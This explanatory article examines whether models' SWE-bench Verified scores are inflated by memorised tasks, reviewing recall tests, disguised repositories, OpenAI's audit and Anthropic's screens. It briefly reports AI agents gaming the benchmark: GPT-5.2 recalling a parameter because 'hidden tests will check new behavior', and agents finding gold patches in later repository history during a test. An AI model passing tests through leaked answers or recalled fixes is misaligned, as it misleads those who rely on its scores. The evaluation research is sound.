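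Accidental overlap with training data can have little effect on scores. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) did not find that overlap with the Pile, a public collection of training text, raised scores on two sets of maths problems or a set of short programming tasks.

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they must estimate what it would have scored without exposure to the benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues do this with a second, similar benchmark and a group of other models. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. The other models' results suggest it should score about 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, which is 35 points higher. The researchers call this gap contamination, whatever caused it, because they argue that models train on so much of the internet that exposure alone is too imprecise a test. The gap can show that a score is misleading,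 but not whether the model memorised answers or trained on similar problems.

### A model that knows Django but not the fix

Suppose a model has trained on years of Django code, but the username bug dates from after its training cutoff. Its training data included other patterns ending in `\Z`, and it correctly uses `\Z` here. The data did not include this task or its fix, so the model's score is not inflated. Ramos and colleagues also describe familiarity with a project as "not inherently problematic", and a programmer who had worked on Django for years would have the same advantage.

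The score can still mislead people who work on other code. Suppose the model resolves 185 of the 231 Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified (80%) and 135 of the other 269 (50%). Its overall resolved rate is 64%, with no inflation. A team that uses Django could expect a higher rate, and a team whose project barely appeared in the model's training data should probably expect a lower one. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) treats this as a bias in the benchmark, separate from memory of particular solutions.

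In Angulo and colleagues' view, prior access becomes contamination when it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the ability the score is supposed to show. Knowing Django is part of the ability to fix Django, but it is weaker evidence of the ability to fix software in general. It seems clearer to call this problem distribution shift, since newer Django issues wouldn't reveal it and the remedy is to test on other repositories.

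Contamination is harder to separate from general knowledge when a model has seen the fix, because later copies of Django contain both the fix and a lot of other useful code. Training a comparison model without those copies would also remove much of its general knowledge of Django, so the drop in its score would overstate how much seeing the fix had raised the original model's score. A fair comparison would keep the copies, change only the two corrected lines back to using `$`, and remove any release notes or discussions that reveal the fix.

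## Can models recall the tasks in SWE-bench Verified?

Models can recall at least some of the tasks. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of the Django username task, the model wrote out the gold patch almost perfectly. It is much harder to establish how many of the 500 tasks a model can recall. Researchers test for recall by asking a model for details that the prompt leaves out and counting the correct answers. But a model can also get these details right by guessing well or from general knowledge of the project, and most of the published tests don't fully separate these from recall.

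### Naming the faulty file

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam ran three tests of this kind for *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, released in June 2025 and revised that December. In one, they gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the repository, and asked which file needed changing. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

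On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy ranged from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for OpenAI's o3. The average snapshot has about 760 Python files, so a random guess would almost never be right.

However, some issue texts contain the answer. Liang and colleagues searched them for file paths and import statements, and found that 135 of the 500 gave away a correct file. They therefore also reported filtered accuracy, which covers only the other 365:

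| Issue text | Tasks | o3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away a correct file | 135 | 90% | 86% |
| Does not (filtered accuracy) | 365 | 71% | 51% |
| All | 500 | 76% | 60% |

Filtered accuracy shows that the models weren't just copying paths from the issue. *SHERLOC* (2026), which introduces a tool for finding faulty code, supports this with another model. Qwen3-235B identified 57.9% of the right files on Verified even with all file paths masked in the issue text and no access to the repository. Masking module names and line numbers as well made no difference.

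The models could have named the right files without remembering the tasks, because file names are often easy to guess. In one of the paper's examples, a scikit-learn user reports an error with `RidgeClassifierCV`, and the sample code imports `linear_model`. The file to change is `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. A programmer who knows how Python projects name their files could work that out without having seen the fix, or even the repository. The filter removes some of these clues but leaves in the names of classes and functions, which often point to the right file too.

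### What the comparison sets separate

To find out how far guessing and general knowledge can get a model, Liang and colleagues gave the same test on other sets of tasks. These are o3's results:

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | o3 names a correct file |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% |
| The rest of the full SWE-bench | 200 | 69% |
| Recent issues from Django, SymPy and scikit-learn | 344 | 59% |
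| Early issues from pandas and PyTorch | about 155 | 53–55% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the last row. In the abstract, the highest accuracy of any model is 53%, but a chart in the revised version shows 55% for o3.

A model trained heavily on Django's code, but not on the fixes for particular issues, should do about as well on recent Django issues as on old ones, and worse on projects that were less common in its training data. A model that has memorized particular tasks should do better on the old issues than on recent ones from the same project. A model that is good at popular Python projects in general should do as well on pandas, a data analysis library, as on Django.

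The 7-point gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is the weakest evidence. The tasks come from the same repositories and years, and Liang and colleagues suggest that models have seen more of the Verified ones because developers use that subset most. But human reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear issue texts, and a clear text makes the file easier to find. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) raises this objection and also criticises the lack of uncertainty ranges. For samples of 500 and 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error on o3's gap is about 7 points either way, so the gap could be almost entirely due to chance. All ten models tested did better on Verified, but they all answered the same questions. If the Verified issues are easier, every model will do better on them.

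The recent issues make a better comparison. o3 scored 17 points lower on them than on Verified and 10 points lower than on the rest of SWE-bench, differences too large to attribute to chance. Paths in the issue texts don't explain the drop either, since they reveal a file slightly more often in recent issues (29% against 27%). This is the best evidence in the file test that models recall particular tasks, or at least the surrounding code as it stood at the time.

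Other factors could widen or narrow the gap between Verified and the recent issues. SymPy supplies 35% of the recent issues but 15% of Verified, and its files may be harder to guess. Some recent fixes may also be in files that didn't exist when the model was trained. The recent issues were created after SWE-bench was collected, but not necessarily after each model's training cutoff, so the models may have seen some of them too, which would narrow the gap.

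On pandas and PyTorch, o3 scored more than 20 points lower than on Verified. Their issues reveal a file less often (16.5%), but this explains little of the drop, because o3 would still have scored about 74% if it had kept its Verified accuracy both on issues that reveal a file and on those that don't. Liang and colleagues conclude that models know the twelve SWE-bench repositories unusually well. However, it seems better to measure this by comparing pandas and PyTorch with the recent issues from SWE-bench repositories, because none of those tasks are in the benchmark. The gap between these two groups is only 4 to 6 points, with a margin of error of about 9.

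The age of the issues also complicates this comparison. The pandas and PyTorch issues are the earliest the researchers could get, so their fixes have had years to spread, which should help the model. But projects also rename files. For example, scikit-learn has since changed `ridge.py` to `_ridge.py`, and a model that answered an old issue with the current name would be marked wrong.

Accuracy fell much further on some of the other sets, by up to 47 points on projects written in C#. These drops are weak evidence of memorisation, because the tasks differ in too many ways. The average issue in Verified is 451 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The average request in RefactorBench, a set of requests to reorganise code, is only 15 tokens long, which gives a model very little to guess from.

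### Knowing the files or knowing the tasks?

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file test with two Claude models and added a useful variation. They asked each question twice, once with only the issue text and once with a list of all the files in the repository. They compared Verified with BeetleBox, an older collection of bugs from which they took five popular Python projects, and with SWE-rebench tasks from 2025. The latter are post-cutoff tasks, as the researchers put the models' training cutoff at November 2024. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file:

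| Tasks | Issue text only | Issue text and file list | Gain from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 84% | 11 points |
| BeetleBox | 43% | 69% | 26 points |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 35% | 87% | 52 points |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34% | 74% | 40 points |

Given only the issue text, Claude did about twice as well on Verified as on the newer tasks. When it also had the file list, it did slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified. So on the newer tasks it mostly lacked the file names. On Verified it hardly needed the list, as one would expect if it already knew Django's and SymPy's files, whether or not it remembered the bugs.

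Prathifkumar and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the benchmark's tasks themselves were probably in the training data. They rely partly on a stricter measure, which requires the model to name every file in the fix. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 did this on 65% of Verified tasks but only 12% of BeetleBox tasks.

That comparison favours Verified. The accuracy figures in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* imply that 430 of its 500 gold patches change a single file, so for those tasks, naming one correct file means naming them all. Fixes in the other sets probably change more files, since under the stricter rule Claude's accuracy fell from 43% to 12% on BeetleBox but only from 73% to 65% on Verified. The researchers checked that the BeetleBox issues were clear, but they didn't match the sets by the number of files each fix changes.

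### Rewriting a deleted function

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce whole functions, which are longer than file names. They deleted the function that the gold patch changes, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the function. They then measured five-token overlap, the share of five-token sequences that the model's version has in common with the real one.

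This measure is fairly strict, because code scores high only if it closely matches the wording of the original. If each word counts as a token, the line `if username is None or password is None` contains four runs of five tokens. A model that writes `if password is None or username is None` has produced an equivalent line, but none of its five-token runs match.

The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench tasks and 18.2% on the other sets. This nearly twofold difference suggests that the models had seen more of the SWE-bench code, although projects also differ in how predictable their code is.

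High overlap doesn't show that the models had seen the fixes, because a bug fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged. A model that wrote out the old, faulty version from memory would still overlap heavily with the repaired one. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both versions. If a model remembers the fix, its answer should be closer to the repaired function. The two overlaps differed by at most 6.2 percentage points for any model on any set, so most of the overlap comes from code that the two versions share, which the model could have learned from any copy of the project. Even a small difference in favour of the repaired version could come from solving the issue, because a correct solution tends to resemble the gold patch more than the buggy code does.

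### Continuing code from its opening

In their most direct test, Liang and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a piece of code from a Verified task and asked it to continue. The continuation matched the original exactly on 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks, depending on the model.

These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers ran this test only on Verified. Many of its fixes are short and could sensibly be written in only a few ways. If the opening ends with `if username is None or password is None:`, the next line is quite likely to be `return`, and a model can write that without having seen the patch. Without a comparison set, nobody can tell how many of the exact matches were guesses like this.

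A later study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), offers indirect evidence from another benchmark. It showed models from several developers the first 40% of a hunk, a continuous block of changes in a patch, and counted how often they completed it almost word for word. For comparison, it included hunks from the same repositories that were written after the models' training cutoffs. GPT, GLM and Kimi models completed 1.7% to 9.7% of the benchmark's hunks almost word for word. Their rates were about the same, at 1.5% to 9.0%, on the newer hunks, which they couldn't have seen in training.

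If exact matches on Verified occur by chance at roughly that rate, the 11.7% at the bottom of the range could be mostly good guesses, but the 31.6% at the top is much harder to explain that way. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, openings and standards for a match.

The BOBA study also found that some models remembered code, but not the benchmark's code in particular. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.1% of the benchmark's hunks almost word for word, compared with 14.5% of other hunks from the same repositories that predated its training cutoff. The difference should have been larger if the model had memorised the benchmark itself. Nearly all of the benchmark's material also predated the cutoffs, so the test can't rule out that the model had seen both sets of hunks.

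Longer matching passages are better evidence of recall because they are less likely to match by chance. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build whole programs from a specification, then compared the results with the original public code in twelve-token sequences. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each wrote programs in which more than half of the sequences matched the original on 24 to 30 tasks. The highest overlap for Fable 5 was 98%. Eight other models never passed 50%. Models vary a lot in how much public code they recall, so the results for ten models from 2024 and 2025 can't show how much a newer one recalls.

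### GPT-5 questions three other models

The February 2026 article in which OpenAI reported its audit of the benchmark's tests also describes a more flexible approach. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. It gave GPT-5 the task's ID, issue text, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model could recall. GPT-5 could change the instructions, rephrase the question or write the first words of the answer for the other model to continue. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its approach.

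GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another judge check each "strong" case for leaks. People also reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

One example is the username task. Gemini 3 Flash was given the ID, django__django-11099, and asked for the exact issue text and the complete gold patch, without any mention of usernames or line breaks. It named the right file, `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, and both classes that the fix changes. In each class it changed the end of the pattern from `$` to `\Z`, as the maintainers did, and it gave the correct line numbers. Gemini had no issue to read and couldn't have worked out the bug from the number 11099, so it must have learned what that number refers to. It may have learned this from GitHub rather than from the benchmark, because 11099 is also the number of the pull request there.

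OpenAI describes Gemini's answer as containing verbatim details of both the issue text and the patch, but Gemini seems to have recalled the patch more accurately. It shortened the issue's title, and in its version the report proposes the pattern with `^` that the maintainers merged, while Grosse had proposed `\A`.

The other two published examples are less convincing. GPT-5.2 got the ID of another Django task and part of its title, which says that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It answered with these two lines, which are also in the gold patch:

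`if username is None or password is None:`

`    return`

But the title nearly spells out this fix, and GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. It put them before the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, while the gold patch puts them after it. On a site where people log in by email, GPT-5.2's version could reject every login. OpenAI therefore overstates the match when it calls this the exact gold patch.

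Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy without mistakes, which it is very unlikely to have done by guessing. However, the gold patch deletes these lines, so every agent receives them in the snapshot, and the question already included the behaviour that the fix removed. The answer shows that Claude remembered Astropy's old code, but gives little sign that it knew more about the solution than it could have found in the task.

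*DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, ran a cleaner test by varying what the model was told. It tested GPT-5.4 on 66 bugs without showing it any code. The model got the bug report with its ID, the report without the ID, or only the ID and the project's name. Correct details produced from the ID and name alone point to memory, while details the model produces equally well from the report alone may come from reasoning. Of Gemini's and GPT-5.2's answers, only Gemini's fits the ID-only condition.

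OpenAI also selected its examples from many attempts. With 15 turns on each of 500 tasks, GPT-5 could question each model up to 7,500 times, and a model would probably get some short fixes right by luck. The examples can therefore show that recall happens, but not how often, and OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong signs of it.

OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks, which allows a rough comparison. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI said there was only very light evidence that a couple of models knew one or two of the repositories. If GPT-5's persistence were enough to produce convincing cases on any benchmark, it should have produced more of them on Pro. Part of the difference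 may come from the size of the tasks, because a long patch is harder to reproduce in full, whether from memory or by guessing.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people check the answers of several newer models for signs of recall. They found such signs on more than 65% of Verified tasks for each model.

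## Does recall raise the score?

Recall very probably helps on some tasks, especially where the tests require something that the issue doesn't ask for. But nobody has reliably measured how much it adds to a model's resolved rate over all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the experiments that come closest, it is hard to separate memory of a fix from knowledge of the project or from skill.

The number of tasks a model recalls doesn't show whether recall raises its score. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the 500 tasks but resolved 44.6%, so on at least a fifth of the tasks it showed signs of recall and still failed. On others, it may have remembered the fix but been able to find it anyway.

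The 65% also combines very different kinds of recall. Human experts split each issue text into pieces and showed them to the model round by round, from general to specific, along with the task's ID. The model couldn't see the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for details that weren't in the prompt. Naming the right file or function was enough to count, and models can often guess those. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model produced part of the patch or details of the tests. Those are harder to guess, although later rounds revealed more of the issue and there are few ways to write a short fix. The researchers didn't repeat the exercise on newer tasks, so it is unclear how often a good guess was counted as recall.

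### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues then tested whether models do worse when a familiar repository looks unfamiliar. They changed each task in four ways, none of which altered what the code does.

First, they had a language model reword the issue text, and a second model and a person checked that nothing essential was lost. Second, they replaced the names of the project's files, classes and functions. For example, if Django's `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, `Query` would become `Ledger` in other names too. The real code kept its old names, and a program translated everything the agent read or typed. Third, they shuffled the order of functions and classes within files. Fourth, they rewrote the code around the bug in a different style. After the third and fourth changes, they ran the tests to confirm that the pass-to-pass tests still passed and that the bug still made the fail-to-pass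 tests fail.

All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent, and each disguised score is an average over three different disguises of every task:

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Functions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
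| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four changes, these models lost 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.

Replacing the names caused most of the drop in scores. That change alone lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four changes together, and it lowered GPT-5.1's by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for all four. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model's score. This is weak evidence against the idea that models recognise a task by its wording and then reproduce a stored answer, though a model might recognise a paraphrase too.

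The disguise also roughly doubled the number of actions the agents took per task, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. For both models, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, such as moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small pieces of code to see what they did.

One Django task shows how this happens. The issue reports that Django overwrites users' own versions of the `get_FOO_display()` method. In the ordinary repository, the agent searched for that pattern in the folder for database models and quickly found the faulty code. In the disguised repository, the code was in a folder called `storage_engine` and the method's name began with `render_`. The agent looked through much of the repository before settling on the right place. It needed 217 actions instead of 37, but submitted the same patch. The limit was 250 actions, so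 it might have run out on a slightly harder task.

Familiar names therefore save an agent a lot of searching and let it solve some issues it would otherwise fail. But a model can have learned Django's names without having seen the fix for a particular bug. The new names may also be worse, as a class called `Ledger` sounds like it handles accounts rather than database queries. For both reasons, the drops could overstate score inflation. They could also understate it, because a model that has memorised the maintainers' fix may recognise the bug under other names.

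Chen and colleagues had the data for a more direct test, but their paper doesn't report it. They had sorted the tasks by how much each model recalled, and they knew which tasks each model solved in their original form but failed when disguised. If those failures were concentrated among tasks where the model had recalled the patch itself, memory of the fix would be the likely cause.

### The control on newer tasks

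If the disguise makes any task harder, it should also lower scores on tasks that the model can't have seen. Chen and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, all created after the model's release. The model resolved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. They conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks inherently harder, and that the models scored lower on Verified because it removed familiar cues.

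The control is too small to support this. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, or about 24% of its successes. Losing the same proportion of 17.27% would mean a drop of about 4 points, which is four or five tasks. The standard error of a score of 17.27% on 110 tasks is nearly as large:

√(0.1727 × 0.8273 / 110) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

Both scores come from the same tasks, so the error on the difference may be somewhat smaller, depending on how many tasks changed from pass to fail or back. Even so, chance could hide a drop of four or five tasks. The result makes a drop of 11 points very unlikely, but there was no reason to expect one that large from a model that scored only 17. The 19 tasks it resolved were presumably also among the easiest, where a disguise would do the least harm.

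The change in effort is better evidence because it is measured on all 110 tasks, not just the 19 successes. Disguising the names made GPT-5.4-mini take 8% more actions on the newer tasks and 76% more on Verified. Something about the Verified tasks made the original names more useful. But the two sets come from different repositories, and Chen and colleagues report that the extra effort was greater in old and widely used projects. That is consistent with the model knowing those projects, whether or not it has seen the fixes.

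A more useful control would be recent issues from Django, SymPy and the other Verified projects. A model's training data would include the names used in those projects but not the fixes. If the disguise lowered the model's score as much as on Verified, the experiment would be measuring familiarity with the project. If the score fell much less, memory of particular fixes would better explain the drop on Verified.

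### Solving tasks that should be nearly impossible

Some tasks show more directly whether recall raises the score, because their tests require details that an agent can't find in the issue or the code. OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

One of them, the Django task whose tests require the `edit_only` parameter, is the clearest published case of memory helping a model to pass. GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django had added the parameter, then noted that its snapshot of Django was a development version of 4.1 and might be too early to include it. It decided to add the parameter itself, writing, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

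Even here, GPT-5.2 might have passed without the memory, because `edit_only` is a fairly natural name for an option that lets people edit existing entries but not add new ones. OpenAI also didn't publish GPT-5.2's reasoning for the other 30 tasks. If memory alone explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 points of the model's score. Some of those successes probably had other causes, but memory may also have helped on tasks that nobody thought impossible, so the inflation could be lower or higher than 6.2 points.

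The same puzzle appears on a larger scale in the scores of newer models. If the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty (16.4% of the benchmark) really were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* gives that model's score as 87.6%, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, and the top scores had reached 97% by September. Even if every task that a model failed was one of the 82, it must have passed many of the others:

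| Model | Resolved rate | Tasks failed | Faulty tasks it must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 96 | Possibly none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 62 | At least 20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | About 30 | At least 51 |
| Top scores by September 2026 | 97% | 15 | At least 67 |

This surprised people who had been following the benchmark. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos system card preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and hadn't been sure 93.9% was possible. Readers on the forum Hacker News noticed the conflict with OpenAI's audit and suggested several explanations.

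A model that has seen the merged fixes may score higher because it remembers the function name that the Pylint tests import, or that the SymPy tests cover more than the issue describes.

Another possible explanation is that newer models are better at guessing what a project's developers would do. One reader found Claude good at matching the style of the code it was working on. The Pylint tests import `get_annotation` alongside a function called `get_visibility`, so the name at least follows a pattern, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of writing such a function. A thorough model might also extend the SymPy function without being asked. Guessing well is a skill, but it isn't quite the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

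OpenAI may also have overstated how hard the tasks are. It called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and the ceiling of 83.6% follows only if they are all impossible. But o3 may have solved some of them occasionally, because the audit covered every task that o3 didn't solve consistently. The audit could still be right about the faults, since a test can reject many correct patches and accept others.

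An agent could also have found the published fix during the test. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) mentions a known flaw in SWE-bench that let agents find gold patches in the repository's later history.

A mixture of these seems most likely, but the proportions can't be worked out from the scores alone. A model that scores 97% has passed at least four-fifths of the supposedly impossible tasks, so most of them are possible for a model that remembers or guesses well. New tasks with similar hidden requirements would help to separate memory from guessing, because only a model that guesses well should pass any of them.

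### Anthropic's memorization screens

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that memory isn't the main reason for their high scores. It described its evidence in the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's online notes on the system card, a Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that the model being tested had memorised the answer. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but overlap that any competent programmer would produce did not. That exception matters for tasks like the username bug, where almost every correct patch changes the same two lines in nearly the same way.

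Anthropic removed a task from every model's score if any model's patch for it looked suspicious. A cut-off of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, depending on the version of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which is 13.1 points on Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

Suppose the screen removed 15% of Verified, or 75 tasks, and Mythos Preview had passed all of them. It would still have passed about 394 of the other 425, or 93%, which is strong evidence that it didn't get most of its score by copying gold patches. But if it had passed all 75 only because it remembered them, its score without that memory would have been about 79%, not 93.9%. The true effect is probably much smaller, since a model this capable would have solved many of the 75 anyway. Still, a model can score very high on the unflagged tasks and have a considerably inflated total.

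The screen also checks for copied text, so it can miss cases where a model remembers something useful but copies nothing. In the Django task, GPT-5.2 only needed to remember the name `edit_only` and could write the rest of the code itself, and a patch written this way might look nothing like the gold patch.

Another detail in Bowne-Anderson's notes partly favours the memory explanation. As Anthropic loosened the filter and let more suspicious tasks back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The suspicious tasks were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the hard tasks, or it may be a better model that solves them correctly and so ends up close to the gold patch. It would help to know how many of Anthropic's flagged tasks are among OpenAI's 82, because a large overlap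 would suggest that memory explains much of how Mythos Preview got past the supposed ceiling.

Anthropic made a similar argument for Opus 4.7. It wrote in a footnote to its announcement that its screens had flagged some tasks, but that without them "Opus 4.7's margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds" (quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*). The blog post objects that Anthropic didn't identify the flagged tasks or give the recalculated score. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores, but the footnote's wording suggests it included them.

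Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 also doesn't show how much either score depends on memory. If memory added 10 points to each model's score, Opus 4.7 would still lead by 6.8 points (87.6% to 80.8%), but both scores would be badly inflated. The footnote supports only the claim that Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6.

Raghavendra and colleagues screened their own benchmark by counting the lines that passing patches shared with the gold patches. On refactoring tasks, the average overlap was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means identical sets of added lines. They reasonably conclude that the models weren't reproducing whole gold patches. Because these are averages, a few patches could still be exact copies. Like Anthropic's screen, this one would also miss a remembered name in otherwise original code.

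### Taking away the repository

Another approach is to test a model without what it needs to work out an answer. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that normally require a long web search. Without tools or time to reason, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% correctly. Some of those responses were long and worked through the clues, so Anthropic considered the 15.1% accuracy on short responses a better upper bound on memorisation. With tools, the model scored 86.9%, and it might have found many of the remembered answers by searching anyway.

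Song tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 on nine Verified tasks. The model got only the issue text and attempted each task five times in separate sessions. Song assumed that a model which remembers the fix will write the same patch every time, while one that works it out will vary. Separate runs then applied patches to the repository and tested them:

| Task | Reason for choosing it | Five patches | Average time | Passed the tests |
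|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django login (11451) | Reported recall | Identical | 4.5 seconds | 5 of 5 |
| Django usernames (11099) | Reported recall | Identical | 5.5 seconds | 5 of 5 |
| Astropy 13236 | Reported recall | All different | 16.8 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy 7606 | Faulty tests | Almost identical | 7.3 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| Five others | Faulty tests or comparison | Four or five approaches each | 16.5 to 21.4 seconds | 0 of 25 |

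Claude solved only two tasks, the same two on which it seemed to remember an answer close to the gold patch. At first this looks like the link between recall and success that the other studies couldn't show.

But those two tasks are also very easy, with two-line fixes that the issue texts largely reveal. A model that has never seen either task might well write the same short patch five times in a few seconds. Claude's username patch also differed slightly from the gold patch, with a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, possibly because it used the `\A` that Grosse suggested in the issue. That would suggest Claude worked from the issue text rather than from memory.

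The other seven tasks were bound to look worse, because Song chose three for their faulty tests and three because fewer than half of the agents on public leaderboards had solved them. Of the 35 patches for these seven tasks, 27 couldn't be applied to the code. Opus 4.6 resolves 80.8% of Verified when it can work normally, so its complete failure on them mostly reflects the choice of tasks and the setup. Song reports a perfect separation between "contaminated" and "genuine" tasks, but assigned those labels using the same results. Song also acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are too few to generalise from.

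The most useful result may come from the Astropy task. Opus 4.5 had quoted the code that the task's gold patch deletes, so Song expected Opus 4.6 to show signs of memory. But Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches, explained its reasoning each time, and failed the tests. So evidence that one model recalls part of a task is a poor guide to whether its successor will use that memory or benefit from it.

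### Comparing scores by date

The simplest check is to compare a model's scores on old and new issues. When Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023, they found little difference for most models, including two they had trained themselves. The smaller of these scored 2.95% on pull requests from before 2023 and 3.46% on later ones, while the larger scored 3.98% and 3.85%. They took this as a sign that models were unlikely to "cheat" by writing out a more recent version of the repository.

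That was a reasonable conclusion about those models. None of them resolved 5% of the tasks in either period, so memory couldn't have added more than 5 points, even if it explained every success. The researchers also used the same dividing date for all five models. If a model's training data ended before 2023, some of the "old" tasks were new to it too, which would make any difference harder to detect.

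Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* to argue that contamination has had a limited effect on their results. They built a tool that selects which of a project's existing tests an agent should run, and it raised the score of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 65.0% to 70.2% on Verified. But the finding comes from comparing models that scored below 5%, so it provides very little evidence about how much of the much stronger agent's 65.0% came from memory.

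Their better argument is that their tool writes no code and so shouldn't introduce new contamination. The model and the tasks are the same with and without the tool, so whatever the model remembers should raise both scores by a similar amount. That makes the 5.2-point gain much safer to trust than either score. The same reasoning doesn't work for Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, because two different models may remember different tasks.

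To repeat the 2023 comparison with a current model, researchers need many issues from after the model's training cutoff, preferably from the same projects and with fixes of a similar size. If a model resolves 80% of the old tasks and 75% of the new ones, the 5-point gap is within the 95% margin of error even with 500 tasks in each group.

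## How a live benchmark collects and checks recent issues

Collecting many recent issues by hand is slow. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), 68 expert annotators needed about a year to build the 1,632 tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark covering several programming languages. By the time such a set is ready, some of its tasks may predate the newest models' training cutoffs. SWE-bench-Live, which Zhang and colleagues released at Microsoft in May 2025, uses programs and AI agents for nearly all of the work.

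This makes a steady supply of new tasks possible, but updates have been irregular, and no person has checked each task for fairness. Whether a task is new also depends on the model being tested.

### From 8,577 repositories to 93

Zhang and colleagues started with the 8,577 Python repositories on GitHub that had more than 1,000 stars in April 2025. (A star is a user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity.) They kept the 3,316 that had more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks and at least 60% of their code in Python. Of these, 2,609 had a valid open-source licence.

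Zhang and colleagues then looked for pull requests that fixed issues from January 2024 or later and also changed the project's tests. Developers often write in a pull request which issue it fixes. In the paper's example, someone reports a problem with sh, a Python library for running other programs, as issue 743. Pull request 744 begins "Fixes #743", and the maintainers merge it a day later. Not everyone uses such a clear phrase, so the researchers added more flexible matching rules to the original SWE-bench collection script.

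The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, so more than 96% of the eligible repositories contributed none. Conan, a package manager for C and C++, supplied 136 tasks, while more than a dozen repositories supplied only one each.

### An agent that installs the software

To run a project's tests, you first have to install the project and compatible versions of the other packages it uses. This setup had been the slowest part of building such benchmarks. It took over 200 hours for SWE-Gym, an earlier set of tasks. Even two snapshots of the same repository may need different packages.

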